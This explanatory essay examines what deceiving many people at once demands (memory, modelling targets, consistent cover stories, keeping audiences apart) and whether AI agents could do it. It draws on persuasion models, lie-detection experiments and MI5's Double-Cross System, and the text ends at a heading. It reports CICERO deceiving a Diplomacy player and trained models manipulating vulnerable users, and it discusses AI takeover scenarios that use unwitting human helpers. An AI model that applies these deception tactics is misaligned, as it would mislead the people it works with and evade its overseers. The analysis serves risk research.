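# Deceiving many people at once: what it demands, and whether AI agents can do it

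## What does deceiving many people at once require?

Deception means causing someone to hold a false belief or to keep holding one. The textbook case has one liar and one listener. Swindlers and spies often have the harder task of keeping several people each believing something false while those people are free to talk to one another. Researchers now ask whether AI systems, which can hold many conversations at once, could do this.

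Suppose the manager of a small firm wants three people to sign a letter supporting the lease of a warehouse. She really wants to use the lease as collateral for a private loan. She tells an investor that the firm needs the whole building to fill a large order. She tells a colleague that the office will close for repairs and its furniture needs storage. She tells a city official that the building will become a training centre for unemployed people. All three sign. A month later, the colleague and the official sit together at a dinner. The official asks about the training centre, which the colleague has never heard of.

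The manager is the *deceiver*, the person, organisation or AI system that causes false beliefs on purpose or in pursuit of a goal. The investor, the colleague and the official are her *targets*, the people she is trying to mislead. A *cover story* is the set of false claims that a target must keep believing, and she has three to maintain. If she had written to them as an invented property agent, that identity would be a *persona*. The dinner is an example of *contact between targets*, meaning any exchange through which two targets could discover that their stories conflict. *Exposure* is the moment a target recognises the deception. Contact does not always lead to exposure, since the colleague may assume the official has mixed up two buildings. Exposure can also happen without contact, for example if the investor phones the supposed customer and finds that there is no order.

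The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* gives the traditional definition, on which to deceive is to intentionally cause a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. A lie that nobody believes therefore deceives nobody. Deception also doesn't require a lie, because a true but misleading remark can cause a false belief, and so can silence. The most common objection to the definition is that it requires a *new* false belief, when a deceiver may only be maintaining an old one. This objection fits the manager well, because nearly all her work after she has the signatures is maintaining beliefs she has already created.

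Intention is hard to establish in a machine, so *AI Deception*, a survey of the field by Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025), defines deception by its effects. A signal is deceptive if the receiver forms a belief at odds with the sender's own and acts reasonably on it, and this benefits or might benefit the sender. The survey uses the term "sustained deception" for a series of signals that keeps the receiver's beliefs away from the truth, to the sender's advantage. This definition involves only one receiver, whereas the manager is carrying on three sustained deceptions at once, and any of them can cause the others to fail.

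### The four abilities

To get through that month, the manager had to remember what she had told each person, including details she made up on the spot. If the official asked in March whether the centre would still have twenty places, the manager's answer had to match the number she gave in February. An honest manager could check the plans, but a deceiver can only consult her own record of what she said.

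She also needed to track what each of them believed, which could differ from what she had told them. The colleague worked in the office and would notice that no builders had come, and the investor read the accounts. This tracking requires what psychologists call *theory of mind*, the ability to represent what someone else believes, wants and knows, including false beliefs. With several targets, the manager also had to judge what they believed about one another, such as what the official expected the colleague to know.

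Her stories failed at the dinner because they could not all be true of one building. She would have done better with claims that fitted together, say a warehouse for new stock with a corner for furniture and a room for trainees. Each target would then have heard part of a single story, and the dinner would have caused mild surprise at most. The claims also have to fit public facts, such as those in the planning register. Meeting these constraints leaves her less free to tell each person what that person most wants to hear.

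Deceiving many people also requires controlling who hears what, and when. The official's signature may have made the investor's easier to get, so the order mattered. It also mattered that the colleague stayed away from meetings at city hall and that the manager had an excuse ready for the day when no training centre opened.

So deceiving many people at once requires lasting memory, a model of each person, a consistent cover story and planning over weeks. Chen and colleagues give a longer list of what an AI system needs to deceive, including theory of mind, long-term planning, persuasion and tool use. They treat memory only as a support for planning, and argue that larger memories make a model better able to keep up a consistent false narrative. That may be enough for a single target. With several targets, memory doesn't guarantee consistency, because a deceiver can recall every word and still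 have told different people conflicting stories.

### One listener, a crowd, or many people kept apart

Much of the research on persuasive AI concerns a simpler task than maintaining a deception as the manager does. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, define persuasion as influence that appeals to a person's thinking and that the person can in principle resist. They treat deception as the kind of covert persuasion that works through false beliefs. Many of the experiments they review measure how one message changes one reader's opinion. In a typical result, the best of several Claude models wrote arguments about as persuasive as human ones, moving readers by around half a point on a seven-point scale.

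Telling everyone the same lie is easier than telling different people different lies, because the liar need not remember who heard which version. Listeners who compare notes will also find that their accounts agree, which may strengthen their belief. However, the same claim has to suit every listener, and anyone who disproves it disproves it for everyone.

The manager chose to keep her listeners apart. In *The Presentation of Self*, the sociologist Goffman called this practice "audience segregation", in which a person makes sure that the people who see them in one role don't see them in another. He had ordinary life in mind, where people behave differently with their parents than with their friends without deceiving anyone. He observed that audiences often help maintain the separation, because taking a performer at face value saves them time and emotional energy. A deceiver benefits from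 the same habit, but Goffman thought that even a small discrepancy could shake a sympathetic audience.

*Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) shows why a speaker gains so much from keeping audiences separate. In one example, a firm wants bond-raters to think its profits are high and its union to think they are low. Its statements are free to make, and nobody can check them. Let v₁ be what the firm gains if the raters believe the truth rather than the opposite when profits are high, and let v₂ be the same gain when profits are low. Let w₁ and w₂ be the matching gains with the union. If the firm speaks only to the raters, it has reason to be honest in both situations only if neither v₁ nor v₂ is negative. But v₂ is negative, because a firm with low profits would rather the raters think them high. With the union, w₁ is negative, because a firm with high profits would rather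 the union think them low. A public statement reaches both audiences, so honesty requires only that v₁ + w₁ and v₂ + w₂ not be negative. If v₁ and w₂ are 3, and v₂ and w₁ are −1, each sum is 2, so the firm's public statements are credible even though its private statements to either audience are not.

When the colleague and the official meet, they do later what a joint meeting would have done at the start. The parallel is limited because nobody in the model is fooled. Each audience understands the firm's motives and ignores what it says in private. The manager's targets did not know that she was telling other audiences different stories, and she had to keep that hidden as well as protect the stories themselves.

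*Leakage-Robust Bayesian Persuasion* (Haghtalab, Qiao and Yang, 2024) gives an example of how much a leak can reduce a deceiver's earnings. A seller sends private recommendations to three buyers, one trusting, one cautious and one deeply sceptical. She always recommends a good product to all three, but she recommends a bad one to the sceptic only once in a thousand times, since the sceptic would otherwise stop listening. If the messages stay private, a bad product earns her about 0.9 on average, where each sale brings in 1 before costs. If the sceptic's message reaches the other two, the figure falls to about 0.002, because she never sends a discouraging message about a good product, and anyone who sees one therefore knows the product is bad.

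The seller can protect herself against a leak by sometimes discouraging buyers at random even when the product is good, and by recommending the bad one less often. She then keeps a profit of about 0.22 whichever single message leaks. If instead one buyer picked at random makes their message public, she can stop trying to persuade the sceptic and still keep roughly two-thirds of the original profit. These buyers know the seller's rules and reason perfectly, which real targets do not, so the figures don't show how often frauds collapse. But the manager, too, has to give something up to protect against contact, and has to do so beforehand.

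### Why the question arises for AI

CICERO, a system Meta built to play the negotiation game Diplomacy, has already done a small version of this task. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) recounts that it promised England its support while secretly coordinating an attack with Germany. CICERO had to tell the two players different things and keep the conversations separate, but it deceived only England about the alliance, because Germany knew the plan.

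The question matters mainly because, in some accounts of catastrophic risk, an AI gains power through people who help it unknowingly. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that AI agents could soon hire people to carry out parts of a crime. It draws on heist films, where the mastermind may be the only one who knows the whole plan. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that some people are harder to persuade than others, and that a failed attempt to persuade someone may leak part of the plan.

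Accounts differ on how many helpers such a plot needs. The forum post *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* imagines a "portfolio of human proxies", while *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, from the online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory might be enough. Another post, *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms*, uses only one person, "paid, blackmailed, or fooled by the right background story". A willing accomplice needs no cover story, but any account in which several helpers must stay ignorant of the plot assumes all four of the manager's abilities.

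The deceiver could be a human using AI or an AI pursuing its own goal. Jones and Bergen call the first misuse and the second misalignment, and the two have different kinds of evidence. Evidence of misuse comes from real crimes and campaigns. Criminals used generative AI to pose as the finance chief of the engineering firm Arup and got an employee to send them $25 million. A network of 600 accounts running on language models published more than 130,000 posts on X to influence the 2024 US elections. Neither is quite the manager's task, since the reported Arup deception worked on one employee and the accounts were broadcasting. A human operator can also keep the notes and choose the victims, so we can't tell from a successful fraud how many of the four abilities the AI itself had.

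Evidence about an AI's own goals has come largely from staged experiments. In one that Jones and Bergen describe, researchers trained models on approval from simulated users, some of whom were easy to manipulate. The models learned to single these users out. In a therapy exercise, they behaved manipulatively 95% of the time with vulnerable users and 2% with robust ones, although nobody had instructed them to. An experiment like this shows what the model does unaided, but its simulated targets could not compare notes with friends.

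### What an AI agent can remember, and what its copies share

A *language model* is a program that has learned from a large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. A *language-model agent* is a language model run in a loop with tools and instructions so that it can act over many steps. Software gives the model a goal and a list of tools, such as email and a web browser. The model writes an action, the software carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model reads the updated text and writes the next action.

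A model's *context window* is the text it can read at one time, including its instructions, the conversation so far and any results from tools. Its general knowledge is stored in its weights, the numbers set during training, which an ordinary conversation does not change. When a conversation outgrows the window, or a new one begins, the model can no longer read the earlier text unless something supplies it again. An agent in the manager's place could therefore promise the official twenty places in February and have no memory of it in March.

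The usual remedy is *external memory*, which means keeping files, summaries or a database outside the model and copying text from them into its context window. After each exchange with the official, the agent writes a note, and before the next one the software finds the notes that seem relevant and adds them to the context window. Jones and Bergen observe that a model can draw information out of people by asking questions, store the answers, and give each user a unique narrative on the same topic. But every step can fail. The note may omit the number of places, the search may fetch a note about the investor instead, or the model may have the right note in its window and still contradict it. Stored notes alone are therefore weak evidence that an agent has the kind of memory the manager needs, and tests have to check how it uses them.

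An operator can also run many copies of one model at once. The Future of Life Institute lists self-duplication among the advantages that could let an AI take power without being superintelligent. Copying allows more conversations, but each copy works only from its own context window, even though all the copies have the same weights. The copy talking to the investor has no record of what another copy told the official a minute earlier, or even that the other conversation exists, unless that information is in its instructions or in an external memory that both copies use.

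This isolation helps a deceiver, because a copy cannot accidentally reveal a story that has never been in its context window. But isolated copies will also invent details separately, so if the investor and the official both ask when the lease starts, they may get different dates. A shared record would prevent that, but it could bring the investor's story into the official's conversation. Chen and colleagues mention another possibility, so far hypothetical, that identical models might coordinate by predicting one another's behaviour. This might help two copies settle on the same general approach, but one copy could not predict that the official, in the other's conversation, had mentioned a dinner with the colleague on Thursday.

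## How does the difficulty grow with the number of people deceived?

The manager with the warehouse had three targets, so only three pairs of people could have compared what they had been told. A fourth target would have doubled that to six, because the fourth could have talked to any of the other three. In general, n targets make n(n−1)/2 pairs, because each person can talk to n−1 others and halving the total avoids counting each pair twice. Five targets make 10 pairs, 50 make 1,225 and 500 make 124,750.

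Suppose each pair of targets has the same small chance, p, of uncovering a contradiction between their stories, and that what one pair finds out has no effect on any other. With n targets, the probability that no pair uncovers anything, and so the deception survives, is (1−p) raised to the power n(n−1)/2. If p is 1 in 10,000, a figure chosen only for illustration, the deception has a 99.9% chance of surviving with 5 targets, about 88% with 50, and about 1 in 260,000 with 500.

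Going from 50 targets to 500 increases the number of pairs about a hundredfold, so someone who has fooled 50 people without trouble might underestimate the risk of trying to fool 500. To make 500 targets as safe as 50, the deceiver would have to cut the risk per pair to roughly 1 in a million. Under these assumptions, the chance of going undetected is even at about 118 targets and falls to about 1 in 16 at twice that number.

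The risk of exposure also grows with time. If the risk is 1 in 10,000 per pair per month, a deception of 50 people has an 88% chance of lasting one month but only a 48% chance of lasting six.

The deceiver's workload also grows, some parts faster than others. Remembering what each person heard takes one record per target, so that work grows in proportion to the number of targets. The work of keeping the stories compatible grows faster, because a new detail for the fiftieth target could clash with any of 49 other stories. Tracking what the targets believe about one another also grows faster, since each of 50 people may hold a belief about each of the other 49, which makes 2,450 beliefs.

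### When each target knows only a few others

Most victims of a large fraud will never meet, so counting all possible pairs exaggerates the danger. If each target knows exactly two other targets and talks only to them, there are n linked pairs, and the burden grows in proportion to n. Acquaintances talk more than strangers do, so suppose each linked pair has a 1% chance of uncovering a contradiction. The deception then has about a 61% chance of surviving with 50 targets and a 0.7% chance with 500.

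| Targets | Pairs if anyone can meet anyone | Survival at 1 in 10,000 per pair | Linked pairs in a circle | Survival at 1% per linked pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 99.9% | 5 | 95% |
| 50 | 1,225 | 88% | 50 | 61% |
| 200 | 19,900 | 14% | 200 | 13% |
| 500 | 124,750 | 1 in 260,000 | 500 | 0.7% |

The circle is the more dangerous arrangement up to about 200 targets, because its risk per pair is a hundred times higher, but it is safer beyond that. The shape of the network therefore matters more as the deception grows. That shape depends heavily on how the deceiver finds people. Strangers picked from a list covering a whole country may have almost no links to one another. The manager's targets were linked because they all had dealings with the same firm or the same building.

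### What independence leaves out

Real acquaintances come in clusters such as families and offices. If 50 targets belong to ten families of five, each family contains 10 pairs, which makes 100 linked pairs. At a 1% risk per pair, the independent model gives the deception a 37% chance of surviving. But relatives often find things out together. Suppose contradictions come to light only at a family dinner where all five are present, and each family has a 1% chance of such a dinner. Each pair still has a 1% risk, but the deception now has a 90% chance of surviving because it can fail on only ten occasions. For a given risk per pair, clustering helps the deceiver. However, relatives also talk more than strangers do, which raises the risk per pair.

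However, a single sceptic can expose the deception to everyone. The investor, for instance, needed only to phone the supposed customer. If each of n targets independently has a probability q of seeing through the story and then warning everybody, the chance that none of them does is (1−q)ⁿ. With q at 1%, that chance is 61% for 50 targets and 0.7% for 500, just as in the circle, even if no two targets know each other.

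Public records add a risk that hardly depends on n. A newspaper report or an entry in the planning register can contradict the story for everyone at once. If r is the probability of such an event and m is the number of linked pairs, the three risks combine into

survival = (1−r) × (1−q)ⁿ × (1−p)ᵐ.

With few targets, r matters most. A 10% chance of a damaging news story limits the deception's chance of survival to at most 90%, however small and isolated the group. As n grows, the other two factors come to matter more than r, and if any target can meet any other, the last factor eventually outweighs the rest.

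The formula also counts the deception as a failure as soon as one contradiction comes to light, which is often too strict. With 500 targets who can all meet, about 12 pairs on average would uncover a contradiction, or about 24 people, 5% of the total. If those people keep quiet out of embarrassment, or if nobody listens to them, the deceiver can still fool the other 95%. A mass fraud could therefore succeed under conditions that would almost certainly ruin a plot that fails if any one participant defects.

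### One story for everyone, or one for each person

A deceiver can avoid most of this difficulty by telling everyone the same story. Each new detail then has to agree with only one set of claims, so the checking grows with the number of people deceived instead of the number of pairs of people. The remaining risks are that someone doubts the story or that it contradicts the public record.

Telling a few versions of a story, instead of a different one to each person, helps less than one might expect. Suppose the deceiver tells 250 people one version and another 250 a conflicting one. Each person in the first group can contradict each person in the second, so 62,500 pairs of people could expose the deception, about half as many as if all 500 had heard different stories. If each pair has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exposing it, the deception has about a 1 in 500 chance of surviving. Two versions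 are much safer if the people who hear them rarely mix, and the manager was counting on this when she told one story at city hall and another in the office.

In the largest experiment on the question, telling everyone the same story instead of tailoring it to each person gave up very little persuasive power. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models instructed to change their minds. Some of the models received information about the participant, such as the person's starting opinion and the reasons for it. Others had extra training on such data, which also included age, gender and party. Averaged over all the methods, this tailoring added 0.43 percentage points to the shift in opinion, and no method added more than one point. By comparison, an instruction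 to argue with facts and evidence raised the shift from 8.3 points to 10.6.

The same experiments suggest that sending everyone identical text reduces persuasion more than making the same claims to everyone does. A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinion 2.9 points further than a 200-word message by the same model, and with GPT-4.5 the gap was 3.6 points. So a deceiver who tells everyone the same story but discusses it with each target separately should lose little persuasiveness.

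However, the memory problem returns when the deceiver holds conversations. When told to use facts, the most persuasive version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation. At that rate, one conversation with each of 500 targets would produce over 12,500 claims, and some would conflict unless they came from a shared set. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the methods that made models more persuasive made them less accurate, so a deceiver who used those methods would make more false statements that someone could check.

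Other results are more favorable to tailoring. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) reported two experiments in which people read short appeals from cancer charities and could donate part of a ten-cent bonus. Some appeals were generic, some were tailored to the reader's age, sex, politics and religiosity, and some were tailored to a very different person. In the first experiment, with 658 participants, tailoring did not significantly increase donations over a generic appeal. In the second, with 642, participants gave 13.7% of the bonus per tailored appeal, compared with 11.1% per generic one.

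In the second experiment, the appeals written for somebody else raised 11.0% of the bonus, about the same as the generic appeals. But readers found the AI-written ones less convincing than generic AI appeals, rating them 4.55 rather than 4.94 on a seven-point scale. Ratings of human-written appeals showed no clear drop of this kind. These readers had only seen an advertisement that didn't suit them. If a deceiver confuses two targets and sends one a message that refers to the other's story, that person has much better grounds for suspicion.

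The wider evidence on tailoring is mixed. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites one experiment in which GPT-4 beat human debaters when it had demographic information about its opponent, and large studies in which tailoring added little to a strong generic message. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that most experiments have used only generic messages, so the value of tailoring is poorly tested.

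These experiments may also understate how much a tailored cover story helps. They tailored arguments for a single conclusion, whereas the manager changed the supposed facts. The official signed because he believed in a training centre, and no choice of tone would have made him sign for the sake of the investor's large order. The firm in Farrell and Gibbons's model has an even harder problem, since no single story about its profits could suit both the bond-raters and the union. Telling everyone the same story loses little when the same claims can persuade all the targets, but there may be no such story when their interests conflict.

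### Why a deceiver gains when targets cannot talk

Economists have studied the value of separation with models of *Bayesian persuasion*. Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2009) introduced these models with one sender and one receiver. The sender chooses a rule for what to say in each possible situation and must follow it. The receiver knows the rule, sees the message, works out the odds and does whatever seems best. In the standard example, a prosecutor influences the court by choosing which tests and witnesses an investigation will use, but cannot falsify the results.

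Now suppose there are two receivers. The situation is good with probability 1/3 and bad otherwise, and each receiver acts if they think good is at least as likely as bad. The sender wants at least one of them to act, whether the situation is good or bad. Without a message, neither would act, because bad is twice as likely as good.

Imagine 300 cases, 100 good and 200 bad. Suppose first that the sender must speak publicly. She recommends action in all the good cases and half of the bad ones. Both receivers know that her recommendation goes out in 100 good cases and 100 bad ones, so when they hear it, the odds are even and they act. She succeeds in 200 of the 300 cases, or 2/3. She can't do better, because if she recommended action in even one more bad case, the odds would tip towards bad and both receivers would ignore her.

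Suppose instead that she can write to each receiver privately. In the good cases she recommends action to both. In each bad case she tosses a coin and recommends it to only one of them. Each receiver then gets the recommendation in all 100 good cases and in about 100 of the bad ones. The odds that the case is good are again even, so whoever gets the recommendation acts. Since at least one receiver gets it in every case, she succeeds with probability 1.

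Each receiver is fooled equally often under both rules, acting wrongly in about 100 of the 200 bad cases. Public messages mislead both receivers in the same cases, so nobody acts in the other 100, whereas private messages mislead them in different cases, so one of them acts in every bad case.

The scheme fails if the two compare messages. In a bad case only one of them has a recommendation, which never happens in a good case, so both know the truth and refuse. The sender then succeeds only in the 100 good cases, half as often as with public messages. If she knows in advance that they will talk, she can send both the same message again and succeed with probability 2/3, but she loses the advantage of privacy.

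The advantage of private messages over public ones depends on how many people the sender needs. *Persuasion Gains and Losses from Peer Communication* (Kerman, Tenev and Zabarnyi, 2025) gives the formula for n receivers of whom at least k must act, where k is about half of n or more. If the good situation has probability λ, and λ is not too high, public messages succeed with probability 2λ and private ones with probability λ(n+k)/k. With 100 receivers and λ = 1/4, public messages succeed half the time. Private messages succeed 75% of the time if the sender needs 50 people and 56% if she needs 80. If she needs all 100, private messages do no better than public ones, because she has no spare receivers to spread the errors across.

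This fits the general rule in Bergemann and Morris's survey *Information Design* (2019): public information is best for a sender who wants everyone's actions to match perfectly, and private information is best otherwise. Arieli and Babichenko (2019), in *Private Bayesian persuasion*, studied an intermediate case, where the sender gains more from each additional person who acts than from the one before. They found that the best private rule then makes the recommendations to act coincide as far as possible. A deceiver who needs many people to act together therefore has less reason to send them different messages than one who needs only a few people from a crowd, no matter which.

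All this assumes that the receivers know the sender's rule and that she can't depart from it. Bergemann and Morris admit that such commitment may be problematic in many settings, and the assumption plainly doesn't fit fraud. If the sender could break her rule, wary receivers might ignore her private messages, as they do in Farrell and Gibbons's model. Most victims of deception, however, don't know that anyone is trying to steer them. They don't discount what they hear, so a deceiver can lie to them much more often than in half of the bad cases. They may also miss the significance of a mismatch that the receivers in the model would treat as proof. In the model, separation can help the sender even against people who understand exactly how the messages are made and reason perfectly about them.

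### How much contact it takes to undo the gain

In the pair-counting model, every extra link between targets hurts the deceiver, but Kerman and colleagues found that extra links don't always do so in their model. In their example, a company needs five of nine potential clients to adopt its software, and the chance that the software is good is again 1/3. If the clients never talk, the company succeeds with probability 14/15, or 93%. If eight of them form four pairs and partners share all their messages, the probability drops to 8/9, or 89%. Partners see the same messages and so make the same choice, so the company sometimes has to win over six clients to be sure of five. If everyone talks to everyone, the messages are in effect public and the probability is 2/3.

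But if the nine clients form a circle, each seeing their own message and those of two neighbours, the company is back at 14/15. The clients are easier to manipulate in the circle than in the four pairs, even though the circle has nine links and the pairs have four.

Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues (2021) show in *Multi-Channel Bayesian Persuasion* that a sender can do as well as with fully private messages, as long as no receiver sees everything that another sees. Every pair fails this condition. A circle of nine meets it, because each person's neighbour also hears from someone further along. The proof uses secret sharing, a technique from cryptography that splits a message into parts that look random by themselves and make sense only to someone who holds the right combination.

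So a circle that would ruin a deception of 500 people by the earlier arithmetic can leave the sender no worse off here. The models differ in what they let the deceiver do. In the pair-counting model, the stories are fixed and any contact may expose the deception. In Kerman and colleagues' model, the sender knows exactly who talks to whom and can design all the messages together to fit that network. Few deceivers know this much. The manager didn't know that the colleague and the official would be at the same dinner, and a single unexpected acquaintance can upset messages designed for a different network.

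Guarding against contact she can't predict can greatly reduce a deceiver's payoff, and a larger audience helps her only a little. Haghtalab and colleagues studied how much a sender loses by making her messages work even if each receiver sees any k or fewer of the messages meant for others. When each additional receiver she persuades is worth more to her than the last, her payoff can shrink by a factor of about 2 for every leak she guards against, until it is no better than with public messages. Setting constants aside, it falls to that level at about 6 leaks with 50 receivers and about 9 with 500. A tenfold larger audience therefore lets her withstand only about three more leaks, while the number of pairs who might talk grows a hundredfold. These are worst cases. The loss is much smaller for some random patterns of leaks, and it is also smaller when each additional receiver is worth less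 than the last, since her payoff then shrinks by a factor roughly proportional to k.

Targets may also care about what the others think. The investor might sign only if he expected the official to sign too, and the official might be waiting for the investor. *On Information Design in Games* (Mathevet, Perego and Taneva, 2020) studies how a sender can shape people's beliefs about each other's beliefs, as well as their beliefs about the facts. A deceiver may do better by telling the investor that the official is nearly persuaded than by making another claim about the warehouse. But this also gives the two of them a reason to call each other, and the official can easily deny the claim.

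Keeping people apart can work even on those who know they are being exploited. In *Kleptocracy and Divide-and-Rule* (2004), Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier model a ruler who takes wealth from groups of citizens that could remove him if they cooperated. If one group proposes to do so, the ruler taxes it punitively and gives the proceeds to the group whose agreement it needs, which then does better by refusing. Each group can foresee this, so nobody makes the proposal and the ruler never has to pay. A deceiver with enough money could similarly repay a target who has found out and leave the others to bear the loss. This could stop the others from learning of the deception, provided that the deceiver reaches the person who knows before they do.

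## How do human deceivers cope with the load?

Lying to even one person usually takes more mental effort than telling the truth. When the manager told the official about a training centre, she had to keep the private loan out of the conversation, invent a believable use for the building, remember what she had invented and watch him for signs of doubt. *Strategic Interviewing to Detect Deception* (Masip, Blandón-Gitlin and colleagues, 2016) adds that a lie has to fit both what the listener knows now and what he may learn later.

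The psychologists Sporer and Schwandt explain the effort of lying through *working memory*, the small mental store in which people hold information while they use it. *Advancing Lie Detection by Inducing Cognitive Load on Liars* (Walczyk, Igou and colleagues, 2013) summarises their account. Someone telling the truth retrieves a memory and reconstructs the event from it. A liar has to build a story by altering an experience of their own or by using a script, meaning general knowledge of how such events usually go. The story must not contradict itself or anything the listener knows. A liar who has neither a suitable memory nor a script uses so much working memory to build the story that little is left for speaking, and watching the listener adds to the burden.

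The account predicts that liars will struggle most with surprise questions about details an honest person would remember. The official might have exposed the manager's lie by asking where the trainees would eat lunch.

### What the experiments measured

Visu-Petra, Varga and colleagues (2013), in *When Interference Helps*, measured how demanding it is to hold back the truth, which is one part of lying. They had 75 students act out the theft of exam questions from a course email account and memorise five details of it, such as the password. A computer then showed each student short phrases one at a time. The student had to press "yes" for five phrases learned separately and "no" for everything else, including the five details of the theft.

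The researchers analysed results from 73 students, who took longer to deny the details they recognised than to reject unfamiliar phrases. The gap grew when they also had to memorise words from the screen, and grew further when they had to switch between pressing the key once and twice. This fits the idea that denying the truth and doing a second task draw on the same limited capacity. However, the extra slowing didn't make individual liars significantly easier to pick out, and pressing "no" is very different from telling a story.

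Masip and colleagues had liars defend a whole alibi twice, each time by giving short answers to specific questions. Half of the 48 students stole a wallet from a seminar room. The other half spent the time in an office playing Tetris, doing sums, looking up dinosaurs and watching part of a documentary. All 48 then had to convince an interviewer that they had been in the office. Before the interview, the thieves could ask the experimenter anything about what had happened there. They asked 215 questions, 197 about the main events and only five about incidental details. The interviewer then asked each student 16 questions about the time in the office, holding a timer and pressing for quick answers.

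A week later, without warning, a different interviewer asked the same 16 questions. The truth-tellers gave the same answer 89% of the time and the liars 71%. The liars also gave evasive replies, such as "I don't know", to 28% of the questions, compared with 6% for the truth-tellers.

The interviewers, who each heard only one of a student's two interviews, judged correctly just 54% of the time, but people who could compare the two did much better. Masip, Martínez and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Detect Deception from Evasive Answers and Inconsistencies across Repeated Interviews*, gave transcripts of both interviews to 475 students and 142 police officers. Readers who weren't told what to look for were right about 75% of the time. Among those told to look for inconsistent answers, evasive answers or both, accuracy ranged from 60% to over 90%. Deceiving people in writing therefore has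 a drawback, because the targets can also keep the messages and compare them as these readers did.

### When lying is no harder

Masip and colleagues designed their interviews to defeat a strategy that had worked for liars before. In earlier studies, Granhag and Strömwall interviewed people three times over a week and a half and found liars about as consistent as truth-tellers. They proposed that liars deliberately repeat the same story, while truth-tellers try to remember the event afresh each time and so make small mistakes. But Masip and colleagues point out that these liars knew more interviews were coming, faced questions they could predict, and gave their first account soon after the event. The manager's position is between the two designs, because she knows she will see the official again and can prepare, but she can't choose what he will ask.

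Preparation makes lying easier. In Walczyk and colleagues' model, someone who hasn't prepared has to decide to lie and then construct the lie, while someone who has rehearsed only has to remember to lie and then recall the answer, perhaps adjusting it a little. The model also explains why liars like to stay close to the truth. Changing one detail of a real memory takes less work than inventing a whole event, and the result is more plausible.

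Whether lying is harder than telling the truth depends on the circumstances. *When is Deceptive Message Production More Effortful than Truth-Telling?* (Burgoon, 2015) lists thirteen conditions that affect the effort involved, including the liar's motivation, the length of answer expected, how recent the event is and how well the two people know each other. Answering "fine" to a question about one's day may take no more effort as a lie than as the truth. Telling a dying patient the truth may be harder than offering false hope. Recalling a distant event may also take more effort than making something up.

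Some of these conditions favour a deceiver who communicates by text. In a mock theft that Burgoon describes, participants felt the least anxiety and mental strain when they used text. Trusting listeners also help. In another experiment, people first gave halting, improbable answers to unexpected questions, but their unsuspecting interviewers helped them reach explanations that the interviewers then accepted. However, Burgoon expects lying to get harder as a deception extends over more conversations, because the liar must stay consistent with more past statements. Burgoon calls this speculative and adds that a cooperative listener may eventually reduce the burden again.

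Direct evidence that good liars have good working memories is also thin. In *Are Intelligent People Better Liars?*, Sarzyńska-Wawer, Hanusz and colleagues (2023) asked 400 people to argue for two opinions they held and two they didn't, one of each in writing and one of each aloud. Raters judged whether the statements were sincere. Scores on tests of working memory, task switching and verbal fluency did not predict whose lies the raters believed. Fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, did, but only for the spoken statements, apparently because people had to make those without preparation.

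All these experiments gave the liar one story to tell or one opinion to fake. None required a liar to keep different stories going with different people for months, so they don't measure how much harder it becomes to keep the stories compatible as the number of targets grows. They do suggest that preparation, communicating in writing, staying close to the truth and choosing trusting listeners would make this easier. The organisations that have deceived people on a large scale have used all four, along with written records and other people's labour.

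### One desk for every story: the Double-Cross System

During the Second World War, MI5, Britain's security service, caught German spies and used many of them to send false reports to Germany. Masterman (1972) describes how this worked in *The Double-Cross System in the War of 1939 to 1945*, which he wrote in 1945 as an internal manual and history. Masterman, an Oxford historian, chaired the committee that supervised the reports, so he writes as a proud insider, but he is frank about mistakes.

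The deceiver in this case was an organisation, MI5, which used its agents as personas. Some agents were real spies who had changed sides. Others were in prison or dead while British operators sent messages in their names, and some had never existed. The targets were officers of the Abwehr, German military intelligence, and the commanders they reported to. Each agent wrote to his own German spymaster, who passed the reports to Berlin. Officers there could compare the reports of any two agents, so contact between targets was routine. MI5 couldn't prevent this and had to keep all the agents' stories consistent.

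Every message to the Germans went through one place and needed written approval from a competent authority. The Twenty Committee, named for the Roman numeral XX, a double cross, met every week from January 1941 until May 1945 to decide which facts the agents could give away. It also compared the agents' reports. If two agents contradicted each other on a fact that was important or easy to check, the Germans would distrust one or both of them. But their reports could not be too similar either, since independent observers never describe things in quite the same way.

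Below the committee, every agent had a case officer who knew the whole history of the case. An agent working by radio sometimes had to answer questions quickly, and only someone who remembered the earlier exchanges could see why a question mattered. Masterman thought an officer should never handle more than two major cases at once, and ideally only one. Keeping up a single parachutist's persona might take six people: the case officer, a radio operator, two guards, an officer with a car to collect information, and a housekeeper.

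The officers kept files because, according to Masterman, nobody can remember exactly what an agent said or implied six months earlier. The files recorded the messages in both directions and the agent's real or supposed conversations and journeys. The file on one early agent, Snow, reached 35 volumes.

MI5 also reduced how much anyone had to invent. If the Germans asked an agent to report on factories in Wolverhampton, he went to Wolverhampton if he could and looked at them as nervously as a real spy would. If he claimed to have a helper, MI5 preferred him to have met such a person, so that he could describe a real face if his German masters questioned him in a neutral country. In Sporer and Schwandt's terms, the agent then had a memory to retrieve and didn't need to build a story under pressure. Masterman had seen spies on the other side give themselves away because they lacked such a memory.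 An interrogator would ask about the ferry across a certain river, and a spy who had never made the journey would describe the ferryman, not knowing that travellers crossed by a bridge.

Another rule was to keep the agents apart. If the Germans discovered one agent, the others would not be exposed, so MI5 could risk him on a dangerous lie without risking everyone. The Germans sometimes linked two agents by giving one the address of another who could supply money. MI5 accepted such links only when refusing would have looked suspicious.

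Through secret sources, including intercepted radio messages, the British could also see whether the agents' reports had reached Berlin and whether the Germans believed them, so they didn't have to infer this from polite replies. Few deceivers have this advantage. Masterman called the combination of circumstances extraordinarily fortunate and warned his successors not to expect it again. The Double-Cross System therefore shows how well central control can work when deceivers can read their targets' messages, but is weaker evidence of how well it would work otherwise.

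### Juan Pujol and his invented agents

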